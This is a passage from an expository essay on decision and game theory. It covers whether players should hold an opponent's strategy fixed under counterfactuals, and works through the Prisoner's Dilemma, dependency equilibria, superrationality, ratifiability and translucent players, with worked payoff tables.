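Her beliefs don't break any rules of logic or coherent belief revision. Those who call them irrational say she ignores the rules of the game. William Harper and Stalnaker, for example, hold that the strategic form of a game already includes the assumption that one player's choice has no effect on another's.

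The second way uses a single objective selection function for everyone, which picks out what would really happen. A player does not know which state she is in, so she applies it to each state she considers possible. The independence condition requires that, for every strategy x, every state ω′ in Bᵢ(ω) and every state ω″ in f(ω′, [x]),

σ₋ᵢ(ω″) = σ₋ᵢ(ω′).

A player must believe that if she switched, everyone else's choice would stay the same. This belief can be false. Suppose Player 2 is a computer programmed to copy Player 1's move. Player 1 would do better to cooperate, but if she believes the computer will defect whatever she does, it is rational for her to defect.

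Bonanno treats the two conditions as essentially equivalent in games of this kind. The condition on causal beliefs implies the condition on suppositions, and a slightly weaker version of the first is equivalent to the second. But the difference can matter once beliefs have probabilities. Suppose Player 1 cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, thinks Player 2 cooperates with probability 0.9, and believes that if she defected, he would do the opposite of what he is doing now. She considers both of his moves possible whether she cooperates or defects, so she satisfies the condition on suppositions. But she violates the condition on causal beliefs, and this affects her choice. She expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 from defecting. To rule this out, the condition on suppositions has to require that she assign his moves the same probabilities in both cases, as well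 as consider the same moves possible.

### Three ways to test a switch

Bonanno found only a few papers that spell out these counterfactuals for games in strategic form. In Shin's 1992 paper, each state in a player's private set of states describes his own choice, of which he is certain, and his probabilities for the others' choices. Shin defines the distance between these states so that the closest state in which the player chooses differently always has the same probabilities for the others' choices. With this definition, a player is rational exactly when he passes Aumann's test, as expected, because Shin has made the independence condition an axiom.

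Eduardo Zambrano's 2004 paper has a different test. It compares the player's strategy with an alternative using the beliefs she would have at the closest state where she plays the alternative. Bonanno shows what can go wrong with this game:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Player 1: bottom | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The model has two states. Player 1 plays bottom and Player 2 plays right at α, while they play top and left at β. Player 1 is correct about Player 2's move in both states. At α she gets 0 and believes that top would give her 1 against right, so bottom fails Aumann's test. Zambrano's test uses her beliefs at β, the closest state where she plays top. There she believes that Player 2 plays left, in which case bottom would earn her 4 and top earns her 2. Bottom therefore passes, although at α she is certain that it earns her less than top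 would.

The two tests also disagree at β. There she plays top against left and gets 2, when bottom would give her 4, so top fails Aumann's test. But at α, the closest state where she plays bottom, she believes Player 2 plays right. Top is better against right, so it passes Zambrano's test.

Zambrano's test evaluates both strategies using the same conjecture, but it uses the one the player would have after switching, not the one she has now. A valid comparison must use her current conjecture for both strategies.

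The example does not depend on Player 2's move changing between α and β. Zambrano requires that only the player who switches acts differently at the closest state, though, as Bonanno notes, the test makes no use of this. To meet the requirement, suppose instead that at the closest state to α, Player 1 plays top and Player 2 still plays right, but she wrongly believes that he plays left. Bottom still passes Zambrano's test at α and fails Aumann's, because only her belief matters. The two tests agree if her beliefs about Player 2's strategy are the same at the closest state as at the actual one.

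In 2006 Oliver Board proposed a test of a player's rationality based on what she believes switching strategies would cause. For each state she considers possible, we find the closest state where she plays the alternative and see what the others do there. We then weight the resulting payoffs by the probabilities she gives to the original states. If no alternative has a higher expected payoff than her actual strategy, she is causally rational.

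In the following model of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Player 1 can cooperate and be causally rational:

| State | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Player 1 considers possible | Closest state where she makes the other move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | C | C | only β | δ |
| β | C | C | only β | γ |
| γ | D | D | only γ | α |
| δ | D | C | only δ | α |

Suppose both players cooperate at the actual state, α. Player 1 thinks the state is β, where both also cooperate. If she defected at β, the result would be γ, where both defect. She therefore expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she is causally rational. She correctly believes that Player 2 is cooperating, but wrongly believes that he would defect if she did. If she defected at α, the result would be δ, where he still cooperates and she gets 3. She fails Aumann's test because it uses only her belief that he is cooperating, which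 makes defection worth 3 to her.

Board proved that causal rationality coincides with Aumann's rationality exactly when players believe that their own switching would not change the others' choices. The condition is sufficient because Board's calculation uses the same probabilities and payoffs as Aumann's if, at every state a player considers possible, the others make the same choices as at the closest state where she switches.

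The condition is also necessary to guarantee that the tests agree, but they can still agree in some cases where it fails. Suppose Player 1 defects, expects Player 2 to cooperate, and thinks he would defect if she cooperated. She violates the condition, but defecting passes both tests because it earns her 3, while cooperating would earn her 2 on Aumann's calculation and 0 on Board's.

### Deliberating without predicting

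We need counterfactuals here only because the player is already certain of her choice. Some philosophers and decision theorists deny that she can be certain of it while still deliberating. The economist George Shackle wrote that if an agent could predict which option he would take, his decision problem would be "empty". Wolfgang Spohn held in 1977 that a decision model should not assign a person probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. Isaac Levi summed up the idea as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

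The way people talk about their options gives this view some support. Bonanno draws on work by Keith DeRose to compare two sentences about driving home. "If I leave at four, I won't get stuck in traffic" suggests that the speaker is still deciding. "If I had left at four, I wouldn't have got stuck" makes sense only if she did not leave at four. On this view, a player who is deliberating uses the first kind of sentence, and we need the second kind only because standard models describe her after she has decided.

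Bonanno therefore suggests giving players pre-choice beliefs. A state still includes what the player ends up doing, but her beliefs are those she had while deliberating. They cover the consequences of each of her options but don't specify which she will choose. She can then have the same beliefs at two states and be rational at only one. For example, suppose Player 1 thinks Player 2 is equally likely to cooperate or defect, whatever she does. Defecting is her best response, so she is rational at a state where she defects and irrational at one where she cooperates. We can judge both choices without asking what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

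An obvious objection is that people often know what they will do. In Itzhak Gilboa's example, most of us are sure we won't choose to jump out of the window. Gilboa replies that a model should leave out a player's beliefs about her own choice only at the moment she makes it. Someone considering tomorrow's choice can predict it much as she would predict another person's, because her later self is in effect a different agent. Levi and Spohn also allow beliefs about one's own later choices. Bonanno agrees because a player who moves twice controls only her first move when she makes it, and can at most predict or intend the second.

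Others think that people can have beliefs about a choice even while they are deliberating about it. James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz both argued for this view in 2002 papers, and Alan Hájek later defended it. One point in its favour is that these beliefs need not affect how a player compares her options. Player 1 calculates the expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting from her probabilities for Player 2's moves. She doesn't use the probability that she herself will cooperate, so it makes no difference whether she thinks this is 0.1 or 0.9.

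It is also hard to prevent Ann from predicting her own choice. In the coordination game, u is her only best response when she gives Bob's two moves even odds. If she knows this and believes that she is rational, she can infer that she will play u. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem requires that Bob can make the same inference, and it would be odd if he could know what Ann will do while she could not. A defender of Levi could reply that when Ann works out that u is best, she is deciding what to do, not predicting it. But then Ann can't take her own rationality for granted in the model until she has finished deliberating.

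Leaving out Player 1's beliefs about her own choice removes the division by zero but doesn't establish the independence condition. Before she chooses, she can still believe that Player 2 will match whatever she does, so we have to decide whether her beliefs about Player 2 at that stage may differ from one option to another.

### Does knowing the other's strategy rule out independence?

Frahm (2016) argues in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict* that Aumann's framework undermines the independence condition. In this framework, anyone who learnt the true state would know what every player does, so Frahm concludes that the players must know each other's strategies. But if Player 2 knows Player 1's strategy, he has no obvious reason to keep his own when she changes hers. Frahm claims that knowing each other's strategies and choosing them independently "contradict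 each other".

This argument depends on an unusually strong sense of knowing a strategy, which Frahm calls cognizance. A player is cognizant of another's strategy if her conjecture would be correct whatever strategy the other chose. In Frahm's example of a shell game, a player who always guesses the left shell is right when the ball is there, but a cognizant player would be right whichever shell the ball was under.

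In Frahm's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners sit with a lawyer who will announce their testimony. Each gets one year in prison if both deny the crime and four years if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets five years. Each can hear what the other proposes to say and change their own answer. If one proposes to confess, the other will too, so neither can betray the other. Frahm concludes that both will deny.

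But Frahm also describes a case that suggests there is no contradiction. The lawyer is present, each prisoner knows what the other will say, and each has decided to confess whatever the other does. Both are cognizant, but neither's choice depends on the other's. Both are also rational, because a prisoner who can't change the other's confession gets four years by confessing and five by denying. This case is compatible with Frahm's more cautious statement that cognizance "typically" leads to dependence.

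Frahm finds the case implausible because both prisoners would be better off if they both denied. When the players are cognizant, Frahm proposes accepting only outcomes where no player could be made better off without making another worse off. This excludes the case where both confess. So the prisoners' choices depend on each other because Frahm assumes they won't settle for an outcome that is worse for both, and not just because they know each other's strategies.

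In some games, two cognizant players also can't both adapt to each other. In Rowena and Colin's game of heads or tails, if each always gives the best reply to the other, no pair of choices is stable, because one player always wants to switch. Frahm accepts that some combinations of responses have no solution.

Aumann's framework does not require cognizance either. A player can know what each player does at a given state without knowing what Player 2 would do if Player 1 switched. Two players can each be certain and correct about the other's actual move, while each believes that the other would make the same move whatever she herself did. Both then satisfy the independence condition.

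The lawyer also changes the game, because a prisoner who can hear the other's proposal and revise his own has strategies he would not have in a separate cell, such as "confess only if she does". If we count such plans as strategies, she can hold his plan fixed, as Player 1 could when Player 2 saw her move before choosing. Frahm would object to this description, because a game in strategic form has no order of events, and one player can respond to another only in a logical sense. But the example is persuasive because the prisoners can hear each other. If they could not, we would need another reason to think that one's choice depends on the other's.

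Frahm also describes two prisoners without a lawyer. Neither can learn what the other will say, but each believes that the other knows his choice and will match it. Both deny the crime, which is rational given their beliefs.

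## Should the opponent's strategy be held fixed when the players think alike?

The prisoners at the end of the last section expect to make the same choice because each thinks the other knows his choice. Two players might also expect this because they are alike. Suppose Player 1 and Player 2 are twins who reason in the same way and face the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same information. Player 2 presumably follows whatever reasoning leads Player 1 to her choice. She therefore expects him to match her move, so she values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1, and cooperates. Bonanno cites Steven Brams and Lawrence Davis, who defended beliefs like hers in the 1970s and 1980s by appealing to the symmetry of the game.

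*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) describes an extreme case proposed by Richard Shiffrin and colleagues. One person makes both players' choices, one after the other, and in between takes a drug that erases her short-term memory. When she makes the second choice, the first is already settled and she can't remember it. Still, it would be strange for her to think she can infer nothing about the first choice from how she is reasoning now.

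Defenders of the independence condition, such as Harper and Stalnaker, reply that simultaneous choices cannot influence each other, however similar the players are. The twins' resemblance may convince Player 1 that their moves will match, but outcomes where they differ are still causally possible, because nothing she does can affect Player 2's choice. Defecting is therefore still better for her, whatever he does.

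Stalnaker also saw that this reply leaves open the possibility that Player 1's choice is evidence about Player 2's without influencing it. He credited this point to Brian Skyrms.

### Evidence without influence

Suppose the twins are only roughly alike. They grew up in one of two equally common kinds of household. In a trusting household each child learns to cooperate with probability 0.9, and in a suspicious one with probability 0.1. Once we know the household, one twin's move gives us no further information about the other's. If we don't know it, one twin's cooperation is evidence that the household was trusting, and the probability that the other twin cooperates is 0.82. If one twin defects, it is only 0.18.

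An evidential reasoner evaluates each move using the probabilities she would have if she learnt that she was making it. If Player 1 reasons this way, she expects 0.82 × 2 = 1.64 from cooperating and 0.18 × 3 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.36 from defecting, so she cooperates. A causal reasoner considers only what her move would bring about. If Player 1 reasons causally, she defects, because cooperating now can't change her upbringing and defecting is better by 1 in either household.

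An evidential reasoner can point out that, among such twins, cooperators get more on average than defectors. A causal reasoner can explain this without recommending cooperation. Nine in ten of the cooperators grew up in trusting households, so most of them have a cooperative twin, but each would have got 1 more by defecting.

The evidential argument can work even if the twins are not exact copies. Suppose their moves match with probability m, whichever move Player 1 makes. She then expects 2m from cooperating and 3 − 2m from defecting, so an evidential reasoner cooperates when m is above 3/4. A forum post, *A case for cooperation dependence in the prisoner's dilemma*, similarly extends the argument from clones to players whose strategies have a known correlation.

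Bonanno defends the belief that the twins' moves will match by comparing it with one that game theorists already accept. Aumann described a third player who knows that two others went to the same business school but doesn't know what it teaches. This player can reasonably expect them to act alike, though neither influences the other. If a common cause can justify that belief about two other people, Bonanno sees no reason it couldn't justify Player 1's belief about herself and Player 2. Such a belief may be farfetched, but it is not necessarily irrational.

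This comparison shows that Player 1 can coherently expect her move to match her twin's, but not that she should use this expectation to choose. Aumann's third player controls neither of the choices he thinks are correlated, so he never has to decide whether to treat one of them as given. Player 1 controls her own move, one of the two she thinks are correlated, and a causal reasoner can accept her beliefs about the correlation and still tell her to defect.

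Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green asked what kind of likeness between the twins would make the matching cells the only causally possible ones. In their 1999 paper, which Bonanno summarizes, they add to the model of a game a relation that links each state to those compatible with the laws of nature there. They think these laws could guarantee that the players' moves match without either move causing the other. They compare this to the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen phenomenon in quantum mechanics, in which measurements on two distant particles give correlated results although neither seems to influence the other. In such a world Player 1 could not end up defecting against a cooperator, so the causal argument would lose one of the cells it relies on. But Bicchieri and Green concede that this interpretation may be controversial, and ordinary twins are not related in this way.

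### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn built an equilibrium concept around correlations of this kind. In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), he set out to show how cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma could be rational. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, keep the standard assumption that the players' choices are causally independent but drop the assumption that they are probabilistically independent.

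The definition starts from a joint probability distribution p over pairs of strategies. Player 1's conditional expected payoff from s is

Σₜ u(s, t) × p(t | s),

where t ranges over Player 2's strategies and p(t | s) is the probability that he plays t given that she plays s. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every strategy that a player uses with positive probability has the highest conditional expected payoff available to that player. If a player uses all her strategies with positive probability, they must all have the same conditional expected payoff.

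In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this distribution meets the condition:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Player 1: D | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Given that Player 1 cooperates, Player 2 cooperates with probability 3/4, and she expects a payoff of 1.5. Given that she defects, he cooperates with probability 1/4, and she expects ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5. She is therefore indifferent between the two moves, and by symmetry so is he.

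In this dependency equilibrium, Player 1 thinks Player 2 cooperates with probability 3/4 if she cooperates and 1/4 if she defects, which violates the independence condition. This is not a correlated equilibrium like the one in Chicken, because if a device sent her the message "cooperate" with these probabilities, she would use 3/4 to evaluate both moves. Defecting would then be worth 2.5 to her, and she would disobey.

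More generally, for every x between 0 and 1, there is a symmetric dependency equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability x. A player who cooperates expects the other to cooperate with probability (1 + x)/2, and a player who defects expects the other to cooperate with probability x/2. Both moves have an expected payoff of 1 + x. As x approaches 1, both players almost always cooperate and expect a payoff close to 2.

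When both twins are certain to cooperate, the problem from the last section returns, because p(t | s) is undefined when the move s has probability zero. Spohn deals with this by looking at nearby distributions in which every move has positive probability. Suppose the twins both defect with a tiny probability ε, mismatch far less often than that, and otherwise both cooperate. As ε shrinks, the conditional payoff approaches 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, which are the figures the twins started with. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that a slightly stricter definition by other mathematicians treats these boundary cases differently, so some Nash equilibria are no longer dependency equilibria.

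Under Spohn's definition, mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. So are some lopsided distributions, such as one where Player 1 cooperates with probability 0.4 and expects a payoff of 1.8, while Player 2 cooperates with probability 0.6 and expects 1.2. The definition therefore shows that cooperation can be consistent with the players' beliefs, but not why they should have those beliefs rather than others. A player who starts out thinking that her twin's choice is independent of hers will defect, which the definition also allows.

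Spohn had earlier argued that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the acts a person is choosing between, yet p gives probabilities to both players' moves. He therefore treats the probabilities of Player 1's moves as other people's beliefs about her, which he considers the only meaningful way to read them in a dependency equilibrium. Player 1 herself needs only the conditional probabilities. To explain where these come from, Spohn says the players believe that their decision situations have a common cause, not that there is a causal loop between their actions. A causal reasoner would ask whether this cause has already affected Player 2 by the time Player 1 chooses. If it has, as in the household example, Player 1 would gain by defecting.

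With more than two players, some may think alike while others don't. *Game theory of undirected graphical models* (2024) represents the players as points in a graph whose lines show which choices may depend on each other. If twins play against a stranger, we can draw a line between the twins and leave the stranger unconnected. The resulting equilibria lie between Nash equilibria, in which no player's choice depends on another's, and dependency equilibria, in which all the players' choices may depend on each other.

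### Perfect prediction

Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that ideal reasoners would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and called their way of thinking superrationality. If reasoning alone determines the right answer, he said, everyone who reasons well must reach it. In a symmetric game, both players will therefore choose the same strategy, so they should choose the one that gives the best result when both use it. Fourny stresses that the players need only apply the same logic to the same assumptions, without any telepathy.

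A causal reasoner can agree that ideal reasoners reach the same answer and still think that the answer is to defect. Hofstadter's premise rules out the two cells of the table in which the players choose differently. His conclusion also requires each player to choose as if she were picking one of the remaining two cells for both of them, and Harper and Stalnaker deny that she can do this.

Fourny extends superrationality to games that are not symmetric, using ideas from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. In Fourny's account, the players are rational in every possible world and correctly predict each other in every possible world. If Player 1 had chosen differently, Player 2 would have anticipated that choice instead. The account covers pure strategies only, in games where no player is indifferent between two outcomes. Here is one of Fourny's examples, with the strategies renamed:

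| | Player 2: left | Player 2: centre | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Player 1: middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Player 1: bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The only Nash equilibrium is bottom and right, with payoffs of 5 and 6. To find Fourny's equilibrium, we first work out what each player can guarantee. Player 1 gets at least 5 by playing bottom, and Player 2 gets at least 3 by playing right. Perfectly predictable rational players would never end up with less than they can guarantee, so we delete every outcome that gives either player less. Three outcomes remain: top and left, bottom and centre, and bottom and right.

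We then repeat the test on the three remaining outcomes. Top now guarantees Player 1 a payoff of 6, because (top, left) is the only remaining outcome in which she plays top. Similarly, left guarantees Player 2 a payoff of 8. Only (top, left) gives both players their guaranteed payoffs, so it is the equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first round deletes the two outcomes where the moves differ, and the second deletes mutual defection.

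By the usual test, Player 1 should not play top here, because she would get 7 by playing bottom against left. Fourny would reply that she can't get this 7. If she were going to play bottom, Player 2 would have foreseen it and would not have played left, because left would then give him 0. She can reason this way only if his choice would have been different, or if she believes it would have been.

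Fourny proves that a game never has more than one such equilibrium, though some games have none. When it exists, no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. This makes the theory much more definite than Spohn's, but its assumptions are also stronger. Fourny, following Dupuy, says that the players need only believe they are perfectly predictable, whether or not they are. Someone who sincerely believes this about herself may behave honestly because of it. The result then describes what people with this unusual belief would do, but doesn't show whether the belief is justified. It would not be justified for twins who merely resemble each other, since each can be wrong about the other.

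### Ratifiability

In the early 1980s, Richard Jeffrey proposed a way to bring evidential decision theory, which he had developed, closer to causal decision theory. He separated deciding on an act from carrying it out. Player 1 supposes that she has made a final decision to cooperate, and forms the beliefs about Player 2 that she would then have. She uses those beliefs to compare carrying out her decision with doing something else. If no alternative has a higher expected payoff, the decision is ratifiable.

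If the twins are identical, deciding to cooperate makes Player 1 certain that Player 2 will cooperate too. She would then earn 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so the decision to cooperate is not ratifiable. Deciding to defect makes her certain that he will defect. She would then earn 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so the decision to defect is ratifiable. An evidential reasoner who restricts herself to ratifiable decisions therefore defects, as a causal reasoner does.

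They agree because Player 1's decision already gives her all the evidence about Player 2 that her act could provide. Whatever makes the twins alike works by shaping their decisions. If she decided to cooperate and then pressed the wrong button, she would learn nothing new about Player 2 from the slip. So once she knows her decision, the probability that he cooperates is the same whether she then cooperates or defects, and she can hold her conjecture fixed while she compares the two acts. The condition for a correlated equilibrium has the same form, with a message from the device in place of the player's own decision.

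The argument also covers decisions to randomize. Suppose Player 1 wins if her choice of heads or tails differs from her twin's. If she decides on heads, she expects him to have done the same and wishes she had decided on tails. The same problem arises if she decides on tails. But if she decides to toss a fair coin, she expects him to toss a separate one, so how hers lands tells her nothing about his choice. She expects to win half the time whichever side she plays, so the decision to toss the coin is ratifiable.

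The two theories can still disagree if Player 1's act gives her evidence about her twin's act beyond what her decision gives. Suppose the twins are so alike that when one fails to carry out a decision, the other does too. If she decided to cooperate but found herself defecting, she would have to conclude that he was defecting too. An evidential reasoner would then expect 2 from carrying out her decision and 1 from departing from it, so she could ratify cooperation. A causal reasoner would still defect. The theories can also disagree if Player 1 doesn't know what she has decided, for instance because she acts on impulse.

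An evidential reasoner may also ask why a decision should have to be ratifiable. Before she decides, deciding to cooperate is a sign that she will get 2, and deciding to defect is a sign that she will get 1. Under Jeffrey's test, she judges each decision as if she had already made it, when her twin's choice looks settled. If she instead evaluated the decisions by their evidential value before making one, she would choose to cooperate and would again disagree with the causal theory.

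### Inclinations and hidden common causes

Before deciding, a player may learn something about her situation from what she feels inclined to do. Suppose the children in the household example learn an inclination rather than a fixed move, and that Player 2 always follows his. If Player 1 feels inclined to cooperate, she gives probability 0.82 to his cooperating, so she expects 1.64 from cooperating and 2.64 from defecting. As with the messages in Chicken, she uses the same probability for both moves, because the 0.18 probability that he cooperates applies only if she feels inclined to defect.

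Write i for her inclination and t for Player 2's strategy. Then for every strategy s that she considers,

p(t | i, s) = p(t | i).

This is the independence condition for a player who has noticed her own inclination. Defenders of evidential reasoning have used the idea to explain why such reasoning need not lead people to choose an act merely because it would be a good sign.

Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Rationality*, make inclinations part of the game. A player can choose a fixed move, follow her inclination, or notice it and apply a rule to it, such as doing the opposite. *A Causal Approach to Game Theory*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, presents the same framework.

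In one of their examples, a couple want to spend the evening together, but Player 1 prefers the ballet and Player 2 prefers football. They get 2 and 1 if both go to the ballet, 1 and 2 if both go to the football, and nothing if they go to different places. Advertising that neither of them notices inclines both towards the ballet or both towards the football, with equal probability. If Player 1 feels inclined towards the ballet, she can infer that Player 2 does too. If he follows his inclination, she gets 2 by going to the ballet and 0 by going to the football. If she feels inclined towards the football, she gets 1 by going there and 0 by going to the ballet. So she follows her inclination either way, and so does he. They get 1.5 each on average, whereas in the symmetric Nash equilibrium without advertising they get only 2/3. (Maiti and colleagues report 0.75, but this doesn't follow from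 their payoffs.)

This works like a correlated equilibrium with the inclination as the message. Maiti and colleagues point out one practical difference, which is that a couple who use a coin must first agree on what heads means, but they need no such agreement to interpret an inclination to go to the ballet.

Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the hidden cause connects a prisoner's inclination to the payoffs rather than to the other prisoner. Each prisoner's circumstances, such as the temper of the police and the quality of the lawyer, affect both the sentence and what the prisoner feels inclined to do. These circumstances are adverse with probability 0.6. If the prisoners ignore their inclinations, the average payoffs form an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner gets about −1 if both stay silent and −1.9 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets −0.5 and the other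 gets −7.

Suppose both prisoners misread their circumstances, so that they feel inclined to stay silent when things go badly and to betray when things go well. If both follow their inclinations, they get about −2.4 each. If both act against them, they get 0 each, and this is an equilibrium. Player 1 can check this by holding fixed Player 2's rule of acting against his inclination. She then gets −7.7 by following her own inclination, −5.3 by always staying silent, −2.4 by always betraying, and 0 by acting against her inclination.

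So the prisoners avoid the bad equilibrium while satisfying the independence condition. They can do this because a prisoner's sentence depends on circumstances as well as on the two moves, and she learns about those circumstances from her inclination. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs depend only on the moves, so defecting is still better whatever Player 1 learns about Player 2 from her inclination.

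Having more of these rules to choose from can hurt a player. In another game from Maiti and colleagues, Player 2 follows his inclination and both players get 0, as long as Player 1 can't act against hers. Once she can, she would gain 2 by doing so and he would lose 2, so he stops following his inclination and both end up with −1. Maiti and colleagues handle this with a preliminary game in which players choose what kinds of strategy to consider. To evaluate a wider choice in that game, Player 1 has to work out the new equilibrium it would lead to, so she can't hold Player 2's final strategy fixed.

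*Sequential Causal Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the framework to games with several stages. In its repeated version of the prisoners' game, a player who cooperates first and then copies the other's last move averages −3.56 per round against an opponent who follows accurate inclinations, while the opponent averages −0.08. *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, also by Maiti and Bareinboim, covers games in which the players' moves and hidden factors affect the situation they face next. Each player uses a rule based on the current situation and her own inclination. In equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her rule while the others keep theirs.

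This last framework assumes that the players' inclinations are independent given the current situation. Once Player 1 knows the situation, she can still learn about her payoffs and what will happen next from her own inclination, but she can learn nothing more about Player 2's inclination. The framework therefore excludes the hidden advertising that coordinates the couple and the shared upbringing that makes the twins alike.

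Even where such common causes are allowed, noticing her inclination makes Player 1's choice uninformative about Player 2's only if the twins' inclinations are all that links their choices. Suppose both feel inclined to cooperate and then consider defecting instead. If they reason identically, they will either both override the inclination or both follow it. Player 1's choice is then evidence about Player 2's even after she accounts for her inclination, so p(t | i, s) still varies with s. A causal reasoner will hold his strategy fixed anyway, because her reasoning has no effect on his. An evidential reasoner will not, unless she accepts Jeffrey's requirement to judge each decision as if she had already made it.

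## What changes if the opponent can detect a switch of strategy and react?

Twins who think alike may expect their moves to match even though neither can observe the other. More ordinarily, a player may expect his opponent's move to change because the opponent might detect a switch of strategy in time to respond. Halpern and Pass use the term "translucent" for players who believe an opponent might do this. Standard theory treats players as "opaque", meaning that one player's change of strategy has no effect on what the others do.

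In one example, two large firms are in a dispute, and each can cooperate or sue. Suing gains a firm a small amount r, and being sued costs it a much larger amount p. If both sue, each gets r − p. Suing is therefore better for each firm whatever the other does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But each firm must first discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak.

Suppose Firm 1 intends to cooperate and is certain that Firm 2 will too. It believes that if it decided to sue, the news would leak with probability e, and Firm 2 would then sue as well. Cooperating is worth 0 to Firm 1, and suing is worth

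(1 − e) × r + e × (r − p) = r − pe.

Cooperating is better whenever pe exceeds r. For example, if suing gains a firm 1 million and being sued costs it 20 million, the firm does better by cooperating whenever the probability of a leak is above 5 per cent.

With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the probability of detection, e, has to be much higher. Player 1 gets 2 if both players cooperate. If she defects, she gets 3 if Player 2 doesn't notice and 1 if he notices and defects too, so she expects 3(1 − e) + e = 3 − 2e. She does better to cooperate only if e is above 1/2. Detection lowers her payoff by 2, only twice the 1 she gains by defecting unnoticed, whereas the firm loses twenty times its gain if it is detected.

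### The revised test of rationality

Halpern and Pass describe what a switch would lead to with a closest-state function, a selection function that always picks a single state. Its value f(ω, i, s′) is the state that would result if player i switched to strategy s′ at state ω. Player i must play s′ in the new state, and if she was already playing s′ at ω, the state must stay the same. The other players' strategies and beliefs may change in any way. One player's reaction may prompt another's, and the closest state is the one where these reactions end.

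Since the function picks only one state, the probability of a leak has to come from Player 1's uncertainty about which state she is in:

| State | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Player 1's probability | Closest state where she defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (a switch would leak) | C | C | e | γ |
| β (a switch would stay secret) | C | C | 1 − e | δ |
| γ | D | D | 0 | γ |
| δ | D | C | 0 | δ |

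Her counterfactual belief, or what she thinks would happen if she defected, gives probability e to γ and 1 − e to δ. In general, let P(ω′) be the probability that player i now gives to state ω′. Her strategy s is rational if, for every alternative s′,

Σ P(ω′) × u(s, σ₋ᵢ(ω′)) ≥ Σ P(ω′) × u(s′, σ₋ᵢ(f(ω′, i, s′))),

where both sums run over all states. This is the same calculation as in Board's test of causal rationality.

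The player evaluates both strategies with the probabilities she holds now. Halpern and Pass give the example of a cautious player considering a reckless strategy. She might play it only in a reckless frame of mind, in which she would also judge the odds differently. But she is deciding while cautious, so the test uses her cautious estimate of what would happen if she switched.

We could instead treat leaks as part of a larger game, as we did with the prisoners' lawyer. Firm 2's strategy would then be "cooperate unless I hear that Firm 1 is going to sue", and Firm 1 could hold that strategy fixed. Halpern and Pass considered this approach but found it complicated. Firm 2's response could also leak, Firm 1 could respond to that, and so on. A strategy would therefore need instructions for an endless series of leaks, and the game would have to specify the probability of each one. It is also unclear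 what it means for a firm to intend to cooperate if it may revise its plan at any point.

Game theorists have long tried to write such responses into strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern discussed a player who finds out his adversary's strategy. In 1971 Nigel Howard let players choose rules for responding to each other's strategies, then rules for responding to those rules, and so on. Halpern and Pass think these hierarchies have not proved useful in applications. In their theory, a player needs only a belief about how the others would react, and this belief can be false. For example, Firm 1 may cooperate because it fears a leak, even if its boardroom is perfectly secure.

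### Which strategies survive?

If Player 1 thinks Player 2 might react, she also has to consider which reactions would be rational for him. Halpern and Pass say that a player counterfactually believes something if she believes it is true and would remain true whichever strategy she switched to. Common counterfactual belief of rationality means that everyone is rational, everyone counterfactually believes that the others are rational, everyone counterfactually believes that the others are rational and counterfactually believe the same of everyone else, and so on. The definition doesn't require a player to believe that she would still be rational after a switch, since that could be true only if all her strategies were rational.

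The consequences depend on what a switch can change. If it leaves everyone else's strategies and beliefs unchanged, counterfactual belief in their rationality adds nothing to ordinary belief in it, because they are as rational as they were before. The players can then choose exactly the rationalizable strategies, as in the second section.

If there is no restriction on what a switch can change, Halpern and Pass prove that the players can choose exactly the strategies that survive the repeated removal of minimax dominated strategies. A strategy s is minimax dominated if some other strategy s′ has a worst possible payoff that is higher than the best possible payoff from s:

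min u(s′, t′) > max u(s, t),

where t and t′ can be different strategies of the opponent. Ordinary strict domination compares s and s′ against the same strategy of the opponent. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is strictly dominated, but it isn't minimax dominated, since a cooperator can get 2 and a defector may get only 1.

This condition is needed because Player 1 can have very pessimistic beliefs about switching. If s is not minimax dominated, it is rational for her to play s if she believes that Player 2 is now doing whatever is best for her and would respond to any switch by doing whatever is worst for her. But if s′ minimax dominates s, even the worst reaction to s′ would leave her better off than the best she could get from s.

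In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, two players each announce a whole number. Both get the lower of the two numbers, and if the numbers differ, the player who announced the higher one gets an extra 0.5. If they can choose numbers from 1 to 4, Player 1's payoffs are:

| | Player 2: 1 | Player 2: 2 | Player 2: 3 | Player 2: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1: 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
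| Player 1: 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Player 1: 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

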